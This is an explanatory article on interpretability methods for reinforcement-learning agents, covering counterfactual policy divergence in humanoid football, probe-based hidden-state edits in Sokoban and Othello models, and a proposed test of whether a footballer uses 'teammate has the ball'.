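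$$\text{CPD}(\pi, b) = \mathbb{E}_{s_b}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'}\mid s_b}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{b'})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_b)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_b$ is a scene at the start of a game and $s_{b'}$ is the same scene with $b$ moved to a random spot on the pitch. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log (p/q)]$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

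After about five hours of training, the ball's CPD was 40 times the teammate's and 700 times either opponent's. By the end of training, it was less than 5 times the teammate's and about 10 times an opponent's.

These ratios exaggerate the differences in behaviour. The footballers' policy is a bell-shaped distribution over motor intentions, and if its spread $\sigma$ is the same in both scenes, the divergence is

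$$\frac{\lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average motor intentions before and after the move. Since the distance is squared, a ratio of 40 means that moving the ball typically shifted the average motor intention about six times as far as moving the teammate did. At the end of training, it shifted it roughly twice as far.

Liu and colleagues interpret the growing influence of other players as a sign of teamwork, but the opponents' influence grew the most. After five hours, the teammate's CPD was about 17 times an opponent's, and by the end it was only about twice as large. The teammate's CPD may have been so much higher early on because the reward for running at the ball depends on which teammate is closer to it.

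CPD also has no direction. A player can get the same score whether it kicks towards the moved teammate, kicks away from it, or runs round it to avoid a collision. So a high CPD shows that the policy is sensitive to the teammate's position, but not what the network represents about the teammate.

Liu and colleagues introduced the measure in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, using a game that rules out two of these explanations. Players pass through each other, so they have no collisions to avoid, and the reward for running at the ball doesn't depend on which teammate is closer. The teammate's position still affected the policy more than either opponent's did, especially between 5 and 20 billion training steps. The influence of all the other players grew from 5 billion steps onwards, as the players began to spread out.

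A staged test in the same study gives more specific evidence, because it measures completed passes. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. After 5 billion steps of training, the agent tried to dribble whether its teammate was on the left or the right, and 100 short games produced 0 passes in one arrangement and 31 in the other. After 80 billion steps, the totals were 76 and 56.

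### Random placements and a random memory

In the 2019 game, Liu and colleagues measured CPD throughout whole matches by replacing part of the observation at each step with each of ten alternatives. They could do this only with a policy that had no memory. A recurrent network's hidden state may encode where the teammate was a moment earlier, so changing the teammate's position in the observation would make the teammate seem to jump across the pitch.

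The humanoids do have a memory, so Liu and colleagues compared the two scenes only at the first step of a game, with the LSTM in a random initial state. This avoids the contradiction, but a random state contains no record of play and may be unlike any that occurs during a match. The comparison also covers only one 30-millisecond action, whereas a teammate's position may alter a player's run gradually over a second or more.

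Because the players and ball are placed at random, the measure's average mostly reflects players deciding where to run, with very few deciding where to kick. The humanoids' pitch has an area of 400 to 1,400 square metres, and a circle with a radius of two metres covers about 13. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere, it would be within two metres of a given player in only about 1% to 3% of scenes. The true share is probably somewhat higher, but still small, since games start with the players and ball in the central part of the pitch.

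To learn about passing, a researcher would put the ball at the player's feet and move the teammate from one wing to the other. The staged test with the humanoids comes close to this.

### Changing the hidden state

Moving a teammate changes much of the network's activity at once. To test whether a particular encoded fact matters, a researcher can leave the scene alone and edit the hidden state $h$. If a probe's output is $w \cdot h + b$, the edit

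$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

raises it by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, which makes the probe more confident that the fact is true. Another option is to remove the probe's direction,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which the probe's output is always $b$, whatever the scene. In both cases the agent continues from $h'$, and the researcher checks whether its actions change as the fact's meaning predicts.

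Any large enough disturbance will change what a network does, so the researcher repeats the edit with random directions of the same length. A random direction in $n$ dimensions typically overlaps with $w$ by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 32 dimensions, for example, a random edit moves the probe's output only about 18% as far as an edit along the probe's own direction, so it mostly leaves the encoded fact unchanged.

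### Steering an agent in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used such edits to change a Sokoban agent's route. They based the edits on their probes for whether and how the agent will next enter each square. The network holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so they could edit the numbers for one square at a time.

They built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route, which it normally takes, or a long one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for a direction of travel to the first square of the long route until the agent reached that square. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In a second set of levels, they used probes for the direction in which the agent will push a box, and tried to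 make it push the box along a longer route.

Each set contained 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table shows how often the edits succeeded, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
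| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often. The researchers still chose which squares to edit, and perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. Five random probes are also too few, because their results varied so widely. In layer 3, success rates for the agent's route averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one random probe must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels.

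The box's route in layer 3 is the more convincing case despite its lower success rate, because the random vectors almost never worked there. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded from the network also switched to the long route, which suggests that the agent was following an altered plan rather than simply being disrupted.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* points out that most of these levels are simple and don't require long-term planning. The levels are therefore limited as evidence about planning, but they are still a good test of whether the agent acts on the decoded route. The method may be harder to apply to football because the humanoids' LSTM has no separate set of numbers for each part of the pitch.

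### Editing the board in an Othello model

The most precise edits were made to a network trained without reward. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small model of the kind used for language, trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. The model receives only the moves, not the board. Its training games consist of random legal moves, so it doesn't learn to win.

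The study found that nonlinear probes decoded the board much better than linear ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to the choice of labels. When they labelled each square black, white or empty, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy. When they labelled the discs "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99.6%. Linear probes on an untrained network reached at most 37%.

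A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be $1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move when $ct = 1$. If the network encodes $ct$ and $t$, then the colour is

$$c = (ct)\cdot t,$$

which is a product, and a weighted sum can't compute it. "Mine" and "yours" are also the more useful categories for the model, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

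Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's internal representation of the board in 1,000 test positions. To flip a disc, they added the direction for its new owner at every layer. They compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the $N$ moves that the model rated most likely, and counted the wrong and missing moves. Without the edit, the model made 2.72 errors on average because it was still predicting moves for the original board. Flipping a disc reduced this to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

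They compared these edits with no edit rather than with random directions, but that matters less here than it did in Sokoban. A random disturbance might well send an agent down another route, but it's very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board the experimenter chose in advance.

Late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be decoded. It may use a simpler method for these positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model computes legal moves in more than one way. A football agent could likewise respond to its teammate through several signals, in which case editing one of them would have only part of the expected effect.

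Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learn very similar features of the board, which can be matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one model, but it does not show whether the models use that representation.

### Activity shared by two interacting individuals

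These edits all start from a fact the researcher has labelled. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, instead looked for activity shared by two interacting individuals, first in mice and then in artificial agents.

They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice that were free to interact. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of the two mice over time, the method searches for a direction in each brain, $u$ and $v$, that maximises

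$$\text{Cov}(Xu,\, Yv) \qquad \text{with } \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1,$$

then for further pairs of directions at right angles to those already found. The directions that were correlated above chance accounted for about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons and 5% in excitatory ones. When a divider separated the mice, no significant shared directions remained.

Shared activity emerged in the artificial agents as they began to interact socially, and disrupting the components that contributed to it substantially reduced their social actions. The corresponding analysis in mice was weaker because it left neurons out of the calculation without disrupting them in the animals. Excluding the inhibitory neurons that respond to social behaviour lowered the correlation between the two brains. This helps to show where the correlation comes from, but it doesn't test whether those neurons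 affect behaviour.

The disruption is evidence that the disrupted components matter for social actions, but it doesn't show that the synchrony itself does. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* goes further and calls it direct evidence that synchronised patterns drive social interaction. But if those components encode what the other agent is doing, disrupting them would make an agent less able to respond to its partner, and the loss of synchrony could be a by-product.

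A further difficulty in applying the method to football would be that two players who both encode the ball's position will have correlated hidden states even if neither encodes anything about the other.

### How edits mislead

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student report by Baldwin from the University of Chicago, describes an attempt to flip the disc on square A1 of the Othello board. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit flipped B2 as well. The model then gave a low probability to a move that was legal on the intended board but illegal on the board it now encoded.

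This could happen because the model doesn't store the two squares separately, or because the probe uses one square as a clue to the other. A two-unit example shows how the second possibility works. Suppose a footballer's network has the units

$$m_1 = s + d, \qquad m_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is whether the teammate has the ball and $d$ is how far away the ball is. The perfect probe for $s$ is $m_1 - m_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But $m_2$ says nothing about possession, and adding this direction lowers it. If the policy uses $m_2$ to judge distance, the player will now act as if the ball were closer. The researcher may see it run differently and wrongly conclude that it uses information about possession.

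Baldwin's report describes a harder case, a model trained on games in which each player preferred one corner of the board and chose the move closest to that corner 80% of the time. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on a model trained without such preferences, so most of the first probe's accuracy could have come from the position of the discs. Editing the model's representation of the preference immediately disturbed its representation of the board. With careful tuning, the edit made a move near the new corner the most likely one but never fully removed the old preference.

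A stronger push gave worse results, because the model then gave all moves similar probabilities, whether they were legal or not. Large edits can produce hidden states that never occur in play. For example, a footballer's network might encode both that a teammate has the ball and that the teammate is 20 metres away from it. The policy was not trained to handle that combination, so its response is poor evidence of how it plays. Edits should therefore be small enough to keep the hidden state within the range it covers in real matches.

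Even an edit that produces exactly the predicted action can mislead, if it works through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose $z = w \cdot h$ always lies between $-2$ and $2$ during matches, and that the only later unit to receive it computes

$$\max(0,\; z - 3).$$

This unit is always zero in play, so $z$ has no effect on the player. If the researcher raises $z$ to 5, the unit becomes active and may happen to make the player run upfield. Keeping $z$ within its normal range would show that the player doesn't use $z$ in a match, because the effect would disappear.

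A failed edit doesn't prove that the policy doesn't use the information, because the network may recover what the researcher removed. In Baldwin's experiments, the Othello model's representation of the board often returned to the true state in the layers after an edit, because the original list of moves was still available. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers to change the model's predictions. They suggest that later layers may still draw on information from before the edit, or that the model may repair itself.

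The best layer to edit may also differ from the best layer to probe. Baldwin replaced the model's entire board in roughly 28,000 tests and got the cleanest results after layers 4 and 5, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. The true board returned if the edit came too early, while a late edit left the model too few layers to compute the legal moves.

If a researcher deletes "teammate closest to ball" once in the football game, the network could recompute it from the positions in the next observation. An LSTM also carries two vectors from step to step, its output and a "cell state" that stores information for longer, so an edit to the output alone leaves the cell state intact. Repeating the edit at every step, as in the Sokoban experiment, makes the network less likely to recover the information but increases the risk of unnatural states.

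### A proposed test for "teammate has the ball"

Liu and colleagues analysed their humanoids with probes, changes to the scene and staged tests, but did not edit the hidden state. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* describes its agents' tactics by their behaviour. For instance, when two attackers faced one defender, the attacker learned to pass or run alone depending on the defender's reaction and the ball's position. Cao's corridor experiment did edit what an agent encoded about its partner, with little effect on longer-term behaviour, but it involved no ball.

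The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would check whether a humanoid footballer without the ball uses the fact that its teammate has it. Liu and colleagues report that when one trained humanoid goes for the ball, its teammate often heads upfield in anticipation of a pass. So if a player uses this fact, making its network encode that the teammate has the ball should make the player run upfield more and towards the ball less.

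The researcher prepares many pairs of scenes, swapping the teammate and an opponent as in the test suggested earlier for the critic, so that the teammate is beside the ball in one version and the opponent is in the other. The player under test starts with the same memory in both versions and makes the same recorded movements for the first ten steps (0.3 seconds), so that its memory can reflect the scene before its behaviour differs.

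Let $m^{T}$ be the policy's hidden state, including the cell state, when the teammate is at the ball, and $m^{O}$ the hidden state when the opponent is. The direction $u$ is the average of $m^{T} - m^{O}$ over half of the pairs, scaled to length 1. This avoids the problem in the two-unit example because the distance to the ball is the same in both versions and cancels out.

In the other half of the pairs, the researcher runs the opponent version but replaces the part of the hidden state along $u$ with its value from the teammate version:

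$$m' = m^{O} + \big((m^{T} - m^{O})\cdot u\big)\,u .$$

The size of the edit therefore comes from a real scene, so the researcher doesn't have to choose $\alpha$. The researcher repeats the replacement at every step for one second, each time using the value from the same step of the teammate version, so that the network can't recover the truth from the next observation.

Let $Y$ be the player's average speed upfield during that second. The share of the scene's effect that the edit reproduces is

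$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{edit}} - Y_{O}}{Y_{T} - Y_{O}},$$

where $Y_T$ and $Y_O$ come from the unedited teammate and opponent versions. If the player averages 1 metre per second upfield when the opponent has the ball, 3 when the teammate does and 2.5 after the edit, then $R = 0.75$. The researcher would calculate the same share for speed towards the ball, and repeat the whole test in reverse by starting from the teammate version.

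For comparison, the researcher applies edits of the same size along 100 random directions. If $u$ were no more relevant than a random direction, it would have only about a 1% chance of producing the largest $R$. Separate probes should confirm that the edit does not change what the network encodes about other facts, such as where the ball is and whether the player has fallen. Edited players should also fall no more often than unedited ones. Liu and colleagues trained three populations independently, so the test could use the best player from each, with a new direction for each network.

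A high $R$ in both directions, well above its value for random edits, would be good evidence that the policy uses information about possession when choosing where to run. A low $R$ would be harder to interpret, because the policy might respond to possession through a different part of the hidden state, or through a combination that no single direction captures. If $Y_T$ and $Y_O$ are nearly equal, $R$ is not meaningful, and the simpler conclusion is that the player runs upfield at much the same speed whichever side has the ball, even if a probe decodes possession accurately.
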